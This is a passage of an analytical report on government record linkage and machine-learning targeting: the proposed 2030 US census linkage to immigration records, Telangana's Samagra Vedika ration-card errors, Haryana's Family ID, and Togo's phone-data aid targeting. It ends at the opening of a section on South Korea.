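A census form without a question about citizenship or immigration status can't show who holds a green card. The Bureau is therefore considering "how best to distinguish" the foreign citizens it would count from those it would not. *The 2030 Census is in Trouble* (Anderson, 2026) describes a proposal under which the Bureau could either add a question or use a "data linkage infrastructure" to match each census response to records of legal status. The records could come from DHS, the Department of War and the Department of Health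 and Human Services, among other agencies.

Anderson, a historian of the census, notes that the Bureau gives no analysis of whether this would be accurate or ready by 2030. The Bureau also has not said whether it would use fixed rules, statistical matching or machine learning. CREW, a government watchdog group, asked DHS for its data-sharing agreements with the Bureau, and DHS replied that it could not identify any (CREW, 2026).

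The hardest problem is whether to count people the Bureau cannot link to any record. It expected about 35 million such people in 2018, and someone who crossed the border unnoticed may have no immigration file. If the Bureau counted everyone it could not link, it would still count many people without legal status and would mainly exclude people who had dealt openly with the government, such as refugees and students. Excluding everyone unlinked would drop many citizens because of a misspelt name or a wrong birth date.

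A model could predict the legal status of people whose records don't link, as the Census Bureau planned to do for its citizenship tables. But federal law forbids sampling for apportionment. In 2002 the Supreme Court let the Bureau impute a small number of missing residents. The Court has never decided whether the Bureau may count people and then leave them out because a model predicts that they lack a green card.

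Even a correct link can lead to an outdated record. Many immigrants get a Social Security number before they become citizens and never report the change. In 2006 the Social Security Administration's inspector general estimated that the agency's main file still listed about 3.3 million citizens as noncitizens.

Some of these errors now appear in SAVE, the DHS system that other agencies use to check citizenship and immigration status. Officials expanded SAVE in 2025 to search Social Security data. In October 2025 Texas announced that it had checked its 18 million registered voters against SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials found that about a quarter of the 97 flagged voters had already given the state proof of citizenship. SAVE flagged so few voters that it probably mislabels only a tiny share of citizens, but a flag is much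 less reliable as evidence that a particular voter is a noncitizen. EPIC (2026) objects to the federal housing department's plan to check tenants through SAVE, partly because of the system's documented accuracy problems.

Linking census forms would be harder than checking voters, because the census does not ask for Social Security numbers. In an invented example, a state has 10 million citizens and green-card holders and 500,000 other noncitizens. The linkage wrongly excludes 1% of the first group, or 100,000 people, and correctly excludes 80% of the second, or 400,000. The state's total would be exactly right, but only because the 100,000 people wrongly excluded happen to equal the 100,000 wrongly counted. In a state with more naturalised citizens, the linkage might wrongly exclude 2% of the first group. If everything else were the same, that state's total would be 100,000 too low, an error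 more than a thousand times the margin that decided the last House seat in 2020.

### What the law allows

Since 1976, federal law has required the Commerce Secretary to use existing records instead of direct questions as far as possible, if the records are good enough for the statistics required. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's records without consent, but it lets them send records to the Census Bureau for a census. Tax law has a similar exception. The Bureau's own rules call for checking whether a linkage project is the best alternative and serves the public good, according to its *Legal Authority and Policies for Data Linkage at Census*. The Bureau can change these rules more easily than Congress can change a law.

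The law is much stricter about data leaving the Bureau. Section 9 of Title 13, the census statute, forbids the Bureau from using people's answers for anything except statistics and from letting other agencies see them. Staff who disclose answers can go to prison for up to five years. DHS may send immigration records to the Bureau, but the Bureau may not tell DHS who lives at an address. The German court imposed a similar one-way rule when it stopped town halls from using census answers.

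Congress added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act in 1988. The rules apply mainly when agencies compare files to decide who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover money. The agencies need a written agreement, and a board in each agency has to approve it. Before cutting off a payment, agencies generally have to verify the match, notify the person and give her time to contest it.

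These protections do not cover matching for statistics, on the reasonable assumption that statistics don't affect anyone's individual rights. That assumption is harder to defend under the 2026 proposal. A benefit claimant wrongly matched as a noncitizen can dispute the mistake, but a census respondent with the same error in her file could be left out of the apportionment count without knowing it. After the 2020 census, the Bureau ran a programme for correcting the count, but only tribal, state and local governments could use it, and it covered limited types of error, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty & Inequality (2022).

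In March 2025 Trump issued a broader order on data sharing. He told agencies to open all unclassified records to federal officials chosen by him or by agency heads, and to remove internal rules that prevent this. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it does not override the confidentiality of census answers. But it weakens the separation between other agencies' files, and people filling in a census form may not know which files the law still protects.

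### Whether people will still answer

Congress suspended the legal confidentiality of census records during the Second World War, and in 2007 historians showed that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Immigrants deciding whether to trust the Bureau therefore have to consider that the law could change again.

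House Oversight Democrats argue that even talk of a citizenship question harmed the 2020 census. The census missed about 1.5% of Hispanic residents in 2010 and 5.0% in 2020. The dispute over the question may have contributed to this increase, but the pandemic and a shortened period of home visits also disrupted the 2020 count, so these figures can't show how much of the increase the dispute caused.

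A randomised test from the summer of 2019 gives better evidence. The Bureau sent census forms to about 480,000 households, half of them with a citizenship question. The response rate was 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In some areas with many Hispanic or noncitizen residents, the rate was lower with the question. The test counts against predictions of a large national drop, but it measured only the effect of seeing the question on the form. Both groups had heard the same news about the question, so any harm from the publicity would not show up in the comparison.

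This weakens the case for linking in 2030. In 2018 the Bureau's scientists could assume that linking records would not reduce response, because people would see an ordinary form and the Bureau would use the links only for tables. Many immigrants have now heard that the government may check their answers against DHS files to exclude them. A family could reasonably decide not to reply, or to leave out a cousin, whether or not the form asks about citizenship. Even a separate count of all residents would then be less accurate.

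If fewer people responded, the Bureau would also have to make more home visits, and CREW says the Bureau has lost nearly a fifth of its staff. The 2026 field test could have measured some of these effects, but Michigan Public reports that officials switched at the last minute to the form from an unrelated survey, which included a citizenship question.

### Where the proposal stands

The public had until 2 November 2026 to comment. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the rule, reports that 149,928 comments arrived. Most opposed the rule, according to the Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). In the House, 153 Democrats wrote against it and 45 Republicans wrote in support. The Bureau must consider the main objections and respond to them in any final rule, but it does not have to follow the majority.

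In early December the rule was still a proposal. New York's attorney general, who led a lawsuit over the 2020 census, has said the state is exploring legal action. The Commerce Secretary must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028. The next president takes office in January 2029 and could still reverse the changes before the count.

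## Telangana, India: record matching and the loss of food rations

A wrong match can leave a family without food in the Indian state of Telangana, whereas under the American proposal it would slightly change a state's population total. In 2016, Telangana officials began using Samagra Vedika, a system that joins government files on more than 30 million residents, to check claims for subsidised rice. The system linked a rickshaw puller to another man's car, and his wife then had to prove that the family didn't own one.

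India promises cheap grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people. In Telangana, families buy theirs with a food security card, or ration card. According to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), to qualify, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in a city. A family is ineligible if any member owns a four-wheeled vehicle, has a regular job or runs a business such as a shop.

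### The survey of 2014

Telangana began by asking people for their details in a large household survey on 19 August 2014, during its first summer as a separate state. People did not have to prove what they declared. The state intended to use the answers to decide who was poor enough for a pension, but the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* found that the officials who approved pensions had no access to the survey database.

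The auditor found 2.74 million pensioners' households in the survey data. Of these, 435,112 (16%) had land, a vehicle, taxable income or something else that disqualified them, and they had apparently reported it themselves. From April 2018 to March 2021 the state still paid people in such households 17.7 billion rupees, or about $215 million. The auditor also surveyed 480 pensioners, and 32 of them gave answers that showed they were ineligible. Asking people directly evidently identifies some ineligible claimants, but not those who lie.

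The auditor wanted officials to be able to catch those by checking claims against other departments' records of vehicles, land and age. It compared the pension list with the Transport Department's 2017 file and found about 520 million rupees in payments to people who seemed to own four-wheelers. The required in-person checks were also poor. In a sample of 960 pension cases, officials had approved 312 without a verification report and 202 without an application.

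Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, defends Samagra Vedika on similar grounds. He told the journalists that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and "led to corruption". The auditor's findings are a good reason to check records, but not to treat a match as proof.

### Joining 30 databases by name

Posidex Technologies, a company in Hyderabad, built Samagra Vedika in 2016 for the city's police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. (In June 2022, however, the government told the auditor that its pension software had no link to other departments' databases, so some schemes may have used the system much less than others.)

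The system searches as many as 30 databases. India has a biometric identity number, Aadhaar, which helps ration shops check that a customer is the person on the card. It can't be used to check whether she owns a car, and the files that might show this don't all share a common number. A technical study by Amnesty International found that the state had more than 380 million records to join. All had a name and address, and some also had a birth date or a father's name. Names vary a lot between files, so Murali in one may be Muralee in another.

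Posidex's software appears to score pairs of records and accept those above a cut-off, as Splink does. The state says it uses machine learning to identify people, but nobody outside knows which method. After the matching, a fixed rule makes a family ineligible if a linked record shows a car.

Officials made the final decision after checking the system's result. They had to supply reasons and evidence to overrule the result but not to accept it, so busy officials had an incentive to accept it.

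The rule about cars also makes larger families more vulnerable, because one false link to any member disqualifies all of them. If, hypothetically, each person had an independent 1% chance of a false link to somebody else's car, a couple would have about a 2% chance of losing their card by mistake, and a family of six nearly 6%. The same effect occurs wherever a rule applies to a whole household. Every additional file the system searches, such as a property register or a list of government employees, adds to the risk.

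### Bismillah Bee and the car

Bismillah Bee peels garlic for a local business and lives with 12 members of her family in a three-room house in a Hyderabad slum. Until 2016, she and her husband, Syed Ali, could use their ration card to buy up to 12 kilograms of rice a month for one rupee a kilogram. The market price was about 40 rupees a kilogram, so the card saved them up to about 468 rupees a month. Officials cancelled the card in 2016, and she applied for a new one and waited more than four years. In 2021, when Syed Ali was dying of mouth cancer, officials refused her application because the family supposedly had a four-wheeler.

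Samagra Vedika had matched Syed Ali to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. A rule that required identical names would have prevented this error, but it would also have failed to link the records of anyone whose middle name appears in one file and not in another. Syed and Ali are both common names among Hyderabad's Muslims, so sharing them is weak evidence that two records belong to the same person. An address or a father's name might have distinguished the men. Neither the state nor Posidex has explained why the software linked them.

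The false link explains the refusal in 2021, but it may not explain why Bee lost her first card in 2016, since officials gave her no notice and the system was still being tested.

The best time to ask the family was after the software had found the car and before the official refused the card. The official could have shown Bee the registration number, asked whose car it was, and compared the owner's details in the vehicle register with her husband's. Just asking whether she owned a car would not have been enough, because a real owner might say no. A visit to the house would also have helped. In June 2021 the state announced that revenue inspectors would verify pending applications (Telangana Today, *Telangana govt to begin processing of pending ration card applications*, 2021), but Bee says that nobody came.

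She had to check the record herself. With help from ASEEM, a local charity, she found the registration number and traced the car to its real owner. The officials accepted that the system had made a mistake, but then refused her again, saying her family's income was over the limit, although the journalists who investigated her case say it was not.

Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident, applied for a card in 2018. Officials refused it in 2021 because of a four-wheeler the family doesn't own. Her husband can't drive because polio paralysed one of his legs. She told the journalists that she buys the same subsidised rice from dealers who divert it from the scheme, at 10 rupees a kilogram instead of three. In November 2023 the state's High Court found her eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued them. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024.

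Both women had to disprove a claim without having seen the evidence for it. Bee needed a charity's help to learn the car's number, which the state could look up in seconds. The family lost its rice first and then had to find the mistake, unlike under the American rules on benefit matching. S. Q. Masood, an activist at ASEEM, says people could once get an explanation from local officials, but now the officials don't know the reasons either.

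Officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective, the group of journalists behind the investigation, that they follow the software because "people lie and hide their wealth". An official who believes this will also disbelieve claimants who truthfully dispute the software's results.

### How many cancellations were wrong

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Nobody has published how many of these decisions relied on Samagra Vedika. The state did not start using it until 2016, so it can't have caused the cancellations of 2014 and 2015. Officials also cancelled cards for other reasons. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) attributes the loss of two million cards to the technology, which is more than the evidence supports.

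Masood took the cancellations to court. The High Court dismissed his petition in March 2021 because the pandemic lockdown was over. In the Supreme Court, according to The News Minute, the judges noted that the state had considered 17 parameters before cancelling cards, and said it should have been more cautious. The court told the state, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*). Its order of 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 2022), required officials to check in the field every card they had cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives. The order therefore applied to those cards whether or not Samagra Vedika had played a part in cancelling them.

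The latest public figures on this check run to July 2022.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancelled cards that the state had to check | About 1.9 million |
| Applications for verification | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

Officials approved 15,471 applications, 7.5% of those they processed, so the errors were not confined to a few households. If the rate held for all the applications, about 37,000 families would have lost their cards wrongly. The journalists conclude that at least 7.5% of the cards had been wrongly cancelled, but the share among all 1.9 million cards could be lower, because people who knew they were ineligible were less likely to apply. It could also be higher, because some eligible families may never have heard of the check, and officials may have repeated old mistakes, as they did with Bee's income.

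In a fact-check of rumours about new cancellations, Parasa (2024) cites a newspaper report that officials restored far fewer cards, around 983, after verification. That figure may cover only one district.

The state has said that its software "never misses the right match" and attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. If this means that 5% of matches are wrong, then 95 out of 100 families flagged for a car have one. But if it means that the software attaches a car to 5% of the families who have none, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose that a million families hold ration cards, 50,000 of them own a car, and the software finds 45,000 of those owners. It would also flag 5% of the other 950,000 families, or 47,500, so more than half of the flagged families would have no car. Even an error rate of 1% would produce 9,500 false flags, about one in six of the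 total.

The government initially said that everyone it had removed was fraudulent and that removing them had saved large sums. Posidex advertises savings of "a few hundred crores every year" (a few billion rupees). Some of these savings are probably real, given how many ineligible pensioners the auditor found. But if the state calculates savings by multiplying the number of cancelled cards by the cost of the rice, it includes the rice it owed to Bee. It has published no data that would let anyone separate the real savings from rations it wrongly withheld.

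### What Amnesty could and could not establish

Amnesty spent a year trying to test the system. The state had already refused journalists' requests for the source code and data formats because the company had "rights over" them. An official offered one reporter a demonstration, but it was a fast slide show that she could not record or copy.

Amnesty's researchers therefore planned to test EntityMatch, the general matching program on which Posidex based Samagra Vedika. They would invent records, decide in advance which ones belonged to the same person, and see which ones the program joined. By varying the records, they could measure how often it made mistakes and whether it made more of them with some groups. They never ran the test because access to the program cost too much. Even if they had, the results might not have fully applied to Samagra Vedika, which may use different settings.

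The study does usefully explain how such software works and which details the state compares. Its researchers found those details in a presentation the state had given to the World Bank, which began with the money saved and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. Amnesty argues that a government that has paid for such a system has a reason to set a low threshold for a match, since that finds more apparent fraud. This is plausible, but Amnesty doesn't know what threshold Telangana chose, and it could not establish how often the software links records of different people or whether it excludes any group more than others. The evidence that eligible families lost their rice comes from the journalists' interviews and the court-ordered check.

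### Haryana's living dead and the voter rolls

The northern state of Haryana has made similar mistakes. It links several databases into a Family ID that officials use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The database listed Dhuli Chand, a man of about 102, as dead, and the state stopped his pension. In September 2022 he dressed as a bridegroom and rode through Rohtak with a band to show officials that he was alive.

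The Reporters' Collective found that Haryana had declared more than 300,000 people dead in three years, thousands of them wrongly. The chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners whom the state had removed through the Family ID were eligible. That is 70%, far above Telangana's 7.5%, but the figures are hard to compare because Telangana's covers only people who applied for a check. The database also listed a nine-year-old girl as earning 600,000 rupees a year. It isn't clear how many of Haryana's errors came from false links and how many from wrong entries in the original files. Either way, officials could have avoided Chand's case by visiting him at home. Other families spent months collecting sworn statements that their relatives were alive.

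Telangana has also used voter data to check that its pensioners are alive. In 2015 the Election Commission let Telangana and neighbouring Andhra Pradesh link voters' identity cards to their Aadhaar numbers, but a Supreme Court order ended the work that year. From March 2019 to July 2021, Telangana's government compared pensioners' details and photographs with voter data, using a connection that the election office had approved for printing voter cards. The Reporters' Collective obtained a letter in which the state's chief electoral officer confirmed this. The government had used data on 216,488 voters without telling his office.

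Those voters had given their photographs in order to vote, so this clearly breaches purpose limitation. A government in either state could also use the same links to deny benefits to its opponents if it added data on which party people support, which the electoral roll doesn't record.

### What has changed by 2026

A new party won power in Telangana in December 2023. According to South First, it invited applications for ration cards, at first using the same technology. In November 2024 it went back to asking people, through another household survey. *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1* reported that the government used the survey to list 668,000 families who qualified for new cards, and planned village and neighbourhood meetings in January 2025 to hear objections. The meetings let people dispute a decision before it took effect, a chance Bee never had. They also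 meant discussing families' poverty in front of their neighbours.

Inspectors now visit applicants too. A presentation by the Telangana Food and Civil Supplies Department (2026) shows an inspector making a field enquiry before two other offices approve or reject the application. Inspectors check for vehicles and electricity bills during the visits, according to *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. Murthy (2025) reports in *Telangana* that by July 2025 the state had approved 369,095 new cards that year and rejected 16,391 applications. Over 2.8 million applications had come in, so most applicants were still waiting. By April 2026 the state had 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people, up from about nine million cards a year earlier.

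The central government still uses linked records to identify suspicious ration cards. In May 2025 it sent Telangana a list of 96,240 cards that its analysis of a national database had flagged. UNI (2025) reported that officials had started to verify these cards and that the minister promised to exclude no genuine claimant. Checking cards before cancelling them is what the Supreme Court wanted.

Ration card cancellations have continued. INDToday's *Ration Card Cancellation in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh* reports 140,947 in Telangana over ten months. Officials told Parliament the reasons were ineligibility, fake cards, migration and death, but did not give figures for each or say how many of these families received a visit before losing their cards.

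When records show that people have died, the state still deletes them from the ration database first and leaves them to correct any mistake afterwards. It has removed 538,550 people after running death records from local authorities through a "360° application", which is apparently Samagra Vedika or a successor. It puts the saving at 1.08 billion rupees. People who were wrongly deleted can now restore their entries by scanning a fingerprint or an iris at a ration shop, which proves they are alive. This is far easier than what Chand had to do in Haryana, but it would not have helped Bee, who could not have used a scan to prove that her husband had no car.

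## Togo: choosing aid recipients from phone records

Togo had no register of poor households when Covid-19 reached it in March 2020. More than half of its 8 million people lived below the international poverty line, and the lockdown stopped many of them from working. The government wanted to send them cash quickly. It chose the first recipients by the occupation on their voter registration, and later used machine learning to identify poor people in rural areas from their phone use.

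Togo's system could wrongly estimate how poor someone was even if it attached every phone record to the right person. In Telangana, by contrast, families lost their rice when software mixed up two people's records.

### Cash by mobile phone

Togo's last census, in 2011, had collected no data on wealth, and later surveys reached only a small fraction of households. The best list available was the voter register, which officials had updated in late 2019. It covered about 87% of adults and recorded their home area and occupation.

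The government launched its cash programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), on 8 April 2020. People could enrol and be paid without meeting an official. They dialled a short code on any mobile phone, entered their voter card number and answered a few questions in a text menu. If they qualified, the government sent the money to a mobile-money account, which works through the phone network without a bank.

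In its first phase, Novissi paid about 510,000 informal workers, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers, in and around the capital, Lomé. For three months, women received about $22.50 a month and men about $20. These workers had given their occupation when they registered to vote, so the government was already using their answers for a new purpose.

The government then set out to reach the rural poor, with money and help from the charity GiveDirectly. It limited this phase to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, and could afford to pay only about 29% of the people who registered there. In the survey data, giving priority to informal workers reached fewer of the poorest people than a lottery would have.

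### Three layers of estimates

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed for this phase. To find the poorest cantons, they used existing estimates of wealth for squares of land 2.4 kilometres wide. A machine-learning model trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries had produced these estimates from satellite images. The researchers averaged the estimates within each canton, giving more weight to squares where more people lived.

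Choosing people within the cantons took more steps. In 2018 and 2019, interviewers from the national statistics institute had visited 6,171 households for about three hours each and asked what they spent on more than 200 items. The researchers used these answers to pick the 12 facts about a household's possessions and members that best predicted its consumption. A formula that estimates consumption from such facts is called a proxy means test.

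In September 2020 the institute phoned mobile subscribers who seemed to live in the poor cantons. It got usable interviews from 8,915 people, and the formula turned their answers into an estimate of consumption in dollars a day.

The researchers then matched each respondent's phone number to records from Togo's two mobile operators. The records showed whom a person called, when, for how long and through which mast, as well as their use of mobile data and mobile money. They did not include what anyone said. Software condensed the records into roughly a thousand measures per subscriber, such as the number of contacts and the share of calls made at night. A machine-learning model learned which patterns went with low estimated consumption and scored every subscriber in the country. Under a fixed rule, people were eligible if they were registered to vote in one of the 100 cantons and their score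 was below $1.25 a day.

The government avoided interviewing every applicant, but the model was still trained on survey answers. The proxy means test and the phone model each added error. The proxy means test explained 48% of the variation in consumption, and the phone scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with the proxy means test, where 1 would be perfect. A model that used only the areas people called from reached 0.35, so the scores depended heavily on location.

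### What the error rates mean in people

In the 2022 study, the phone method's exclusion errors were 4–21% lower than those of the geographic options the government had considered, but 9–35% higher than those of methods that would have needed a full social registry, which Togo did not have. These percentages compare one error rate with another, so they don't show how many people each method missed.

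Suppose 1,000 people own phones. The government can pay 290 of them and wants to reach the poorest. The table applies the study's error rates to this example, first for the 100 poor cantons and then for a simulated national programme.

| Way of choosing | Poorest people missed, 100 cantons | Poorest people missed, whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 154 | 145 |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 177 | 160 |
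| Poorest cantons first | 194 | 151 |
| Farm workers first | 171 | 139 |
| Index of household possessions | 203 | 133 |
| Ten-question poverty score | No data | 116 |
| Proxy means test | No data | 107 |

The 21% is the fall from 194 to 154 in the number of the poorest people missed, which means 40 more would be paid. The 4% comes from the national simulation, where the phone method would miss just six fewer people than choosing by canton. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, gives the 4–21% range for the rural programme, but the reduction there was 13–21%. Nationally, a good registry with a proxy means test would miss 107 people and the phone method 145, which is 35% more.

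Each time a method misses one of the 290, a payment goes to someone less poor. A lottery would miss about 206. The phone method did clearly better than that, and better than the geographic options, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find.

The comparison with a registry is somewhat unfair to the phone method, because the researchers built and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, and in practice such formulas become less accurate as they age. The comparison with farm workers is a bigger problem for the phone method. Paying people whose registered occupation was farming would have done almost as well in the poor cantons and slightly better nationally. The voter register already listed occupations, so the government could have used this rule without anyone's phone records, and applicants would have understood it.

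The government could also have paid everyone who registered. Dividing the budget of about $4 million equally among the 154,238 registrants would have given each $26. Aiken and colleagues compared the options with a formula in which the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of a person's consumption, so a dollar is worth eight times as much to somebody living on $1 a day as to somebody living on $2. By this measure, every method of choosing recipients could do better than equal payments if the government paid the right share of people. A formula that gave less weight to the poorest would weaken the case for choosing.

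### People without phones, and phones without a history

The table covers only people with phones. In the survey of 2018 and 2019, 65% of adults owned one. In rural areas the figure was 50% (71% of men and 33% of women). Households that gave interviewers no phone number were also poorer, consuming $1.75 a day per person compared with $2.56 for the rest. The rural programme paid women about 15% more than men, but women who couldn't enrol didn't benefit.

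Several people could register on one phone if each had a SIM card. But a woman who bought a SIM to apply had no calling history, so the model couldn't give her a score. About 27% of the SIMs registered in November and December 2020 had no outgoing calls or texts in the previous months. Some were probably spares whose owners normally used another number.

Many more people dropped out before the model could affect them. The 100 cantons had about 529,000 registered voters. Roughly 40% tried to enrol, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average, so about 29% of voters enrolled. Some of those who didn't try presumably knew they weren't poor, since they were less poor on average than those who did. But applicants had to read the enrolment menu, and a better model would not have helped people who couldn't read.

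### Consent, fairness and appeals

The survey respondents agreed to let researchers match their answers to their phone records. The model then scored more than five million other phone numbers, and the 2022 study doesn't report that anyone asked their owners for permission. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the files on secure university servers, but they acknowledge that it is often possible to re-identify some people in such data.

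Officials also used the scores before people applied. They texted subscribers who seemed to be poor and living in an eligible area, and encouraged them to register. This probably helped some people who would not otherwise have heard of the programme. South Korean officials also search records for people who haven't asked for help, but they follow up with a visit.

Consent would have been hard to obtain properly. For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), Kahn, Pere and colleagues interviewed people in rural Togo between 2021 and 2023. In early phone interviews, some participants wrongly believed that the records included what they had said in their calls. The researchers made pictures to explain what the phone companies stored, and later discussed privacy with villagers in person. The 32 people they asked specifically about privacy worried mainly about shame, jealousy and losing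 control over their own affairs, and less about state surveillance, which privacy scholars tend to emphasise. But call records can also reveal a person's movements and political ties, and people can't easily object to a use they have never heard of.

Aiken and colleagues checked whether the method treated groups differently by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They found small differences in accuracy but no group that the phone scores systematically excluded. Geographic rules produced the largest disparities. However, the test included only household heads with active phones in the national survey, so it could not detect the exclusion of rural women without phones. Accuracy also varied by region, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

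Rejected applicants received a text message telling them that they were not eligible at this time. The 2022 study describes no way to appeal, and it is hard to see what an applicant could have corrected. Bismillah Bee in Hyderabad could at least trace the car to its real owner. In Togo, the estimate of a farmer's income could be wrong even if every call in his file was genuine. The score was built from about a thousand measures, so he would have had no single fact to dispute. Anyone reviewing his appeal would have had to ask him about his household. The 12 questions behind the proxy means test would have been a reasonable start, although applicants would then have had a reason to understate what they owned.

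### The gains that phone records missed

Once the rural payments began, researchers could test whether they could also use phone records to tell if the money helped. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial among 49,083 people who had registered and qualified. Of these, 27,673 were chosen at random to receive five monthly payments of about $14 straight away. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021, without being told beforehand that it was coming.

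In May 2021, before the second group was paid, interviewers phoned a sample from both groups and obtained 9,511 usable surveys. They did not know who had received money and did not mention the programme until the end, which made people less likely to answer out of gratitude. Recipients scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on food security and 0.07 higher on mental health. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of this size would move a person from the middle of the unpaid group to about the 53rd percentile. These gains were small, as were the payments. Recipients also rated their economic position slightly higher, though the evidence for this was weaker.

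The researchers then looked for the same gains without using the survey answers. They trained a model on a survey from before the payments, applied it to phone records from the payment period, and compared the predicted welfare of the two groups. The estimated effect on food security was −0.003 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. A second model, trained on the May 2021 survey, gave 0.005. It did detect a small improvement in mental health. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary of the published trial, puts that improvement at 0.030, less than half of what people reported. A government that relied on the predictions alone would probably have concluded that the payments had almost no effect.

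To test whether the survey answers were simply too noisy for a model to learn from, the researchers had the model predict who had been paid, which they knew for certain. The score was the chance that the model would rank a random recipient above a random non-recipient, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored about 0.52 without mobile-money records and 0.998 with them, because those records included the payments themselves. Receiving the money had barely changed how people made calls, so their calls could hardly show whether they were eating better.

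The trial also covered only poor people living in similar places, which removed many of the differences the model normally relies on. Estimated poverty varies between cantons, so a caller's location helps predict it, but hunger and distress vary mostly within cantons. A family that skips meals for a month may still use its phone as usual.

*Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the trial, adds that predictions gave results similar to the survey's once the researchers combined them with outcomes measured after the payments. The researchers had to ask people again to get those outcomes.

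### How quickly the scores age

The rural programme's model was fresh because the phone survey ended just before enrolment began. Aiken and colleagues found that using a model or phone records about 18 months old would have reduced the share of payments reaching the poorest people by five to seven percentage points. In the example of 1,000 phone owners, another 15 to 20 of the 290 poorest would miss out, which would cancel most of the 23-person advantage over choosing by prefecture. People also change numbers. In the 2020 survey, 21% of the phone numbers had not been on the network in 2019.

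The trial showed a similar loss of accuracy over a shorter period. A model trained on the September 2020 survey explained 3.0% of the variation in estimated poverty nine months later, compared with 4.9% for a model trained on new survey answers. Both figures are low because everyone in the trial was poor.

Traditional formulas also go out of date. *Moving targets*, by Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, used national surveys from six countries to study when a proxy means test, which estimates poverty from information such as housing, possessions and education, needs updating. World Bank researchers found that these tests fail when incomes collapse in a sudden crisis, because a family's house and belongings stay the same at first. More sophisticated machine learning did not help, because the data lacked the necessary information.

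Togo's phone model was trained to reproduce a formula of this type. A seamstress who lost all her customers in the lockdown but still had a motorcycle could score as comfortable under the formula, so the training didn't teach the model to detect sudden losses like hers. The model was better suited to finding people who had been poor for years. The government had chosen that goal for the rural phase, but Novissi began as relief for people who lost work because of the lockdown.

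### Where phone predictions are worth using

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same analysis to Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, supports this distinction between lasting poverty and recent hardship. The correlation between predicted and surveyed household wealth ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo. For food security it never exceeded 0.17, and for income it was about zero. Predictions were better across whole countries than within rural or urban areas alone, which is a drawback for programmes meant to find the poorest people in poor villages. About 1,000 interviews were enough to train a usable model, though more interviews improved it further.

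Several other governments have used related methods. The Democratic Republic of Congo chose cash recipients partly by estimating their wealth from phone data, Colombia added digital financial records to its selection process, and Nigeria used satellite maps to choose urban areas. A World Bank programme now supports work with mobile phone data in 24 countries. The World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting* calls such data "a complement, not a replacement" for household surveys. This is right because a government that stopped its surveys to save money could no longer retrain its model or find out that it had gone wrong.

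The strongest argument for phone data is its low cost. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in southern Bangladesh, where a GiveDirectly programme gave about $300 each to 22,000 households. A proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households, phone records 32%, and meetings of local residents 26%. Choosing at random would have found 21%. But a proxy means test requires a visit to every household. Suppose a programme has $10 million and must screen a million households at $5 each. The visits would use up half the money. The paper estimates that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with small budgets and many people to screen.

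The Bangladeshi project handled consent more carefully than Togo's. The researchers used phone records only from surveyed households that had agreed, and the operators' staff extracted the measures so that the researchers never held the raw records. Only 4% of households had no phone, and those households were no poorer than the others.

The surveyors in Bangladesh also asked people how well off they were compared with their neighbours. The answers correlated more strongly with measured consumption than the phone predictions did (0.40 against 0.23), although they were slightly worse at identifying the very poorest. Nobody's payment depended on the answer. If it had, many people would have had a reason to describe themselves as poor, and the researchers doubt that a real programme could use the question.

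## South Korea: searching linked records for households in need

Togo paid people based on a prediction, without interviewing them afterwards. South Korea's welfare ministry also uses linked records to predict who is in need, but it uses the predictions only to tell local officials whom to contact. An official then phones or visits and asks what is wrong. The system is meant to find people who could get help but have never applied for it.

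### The deaths in Songpa

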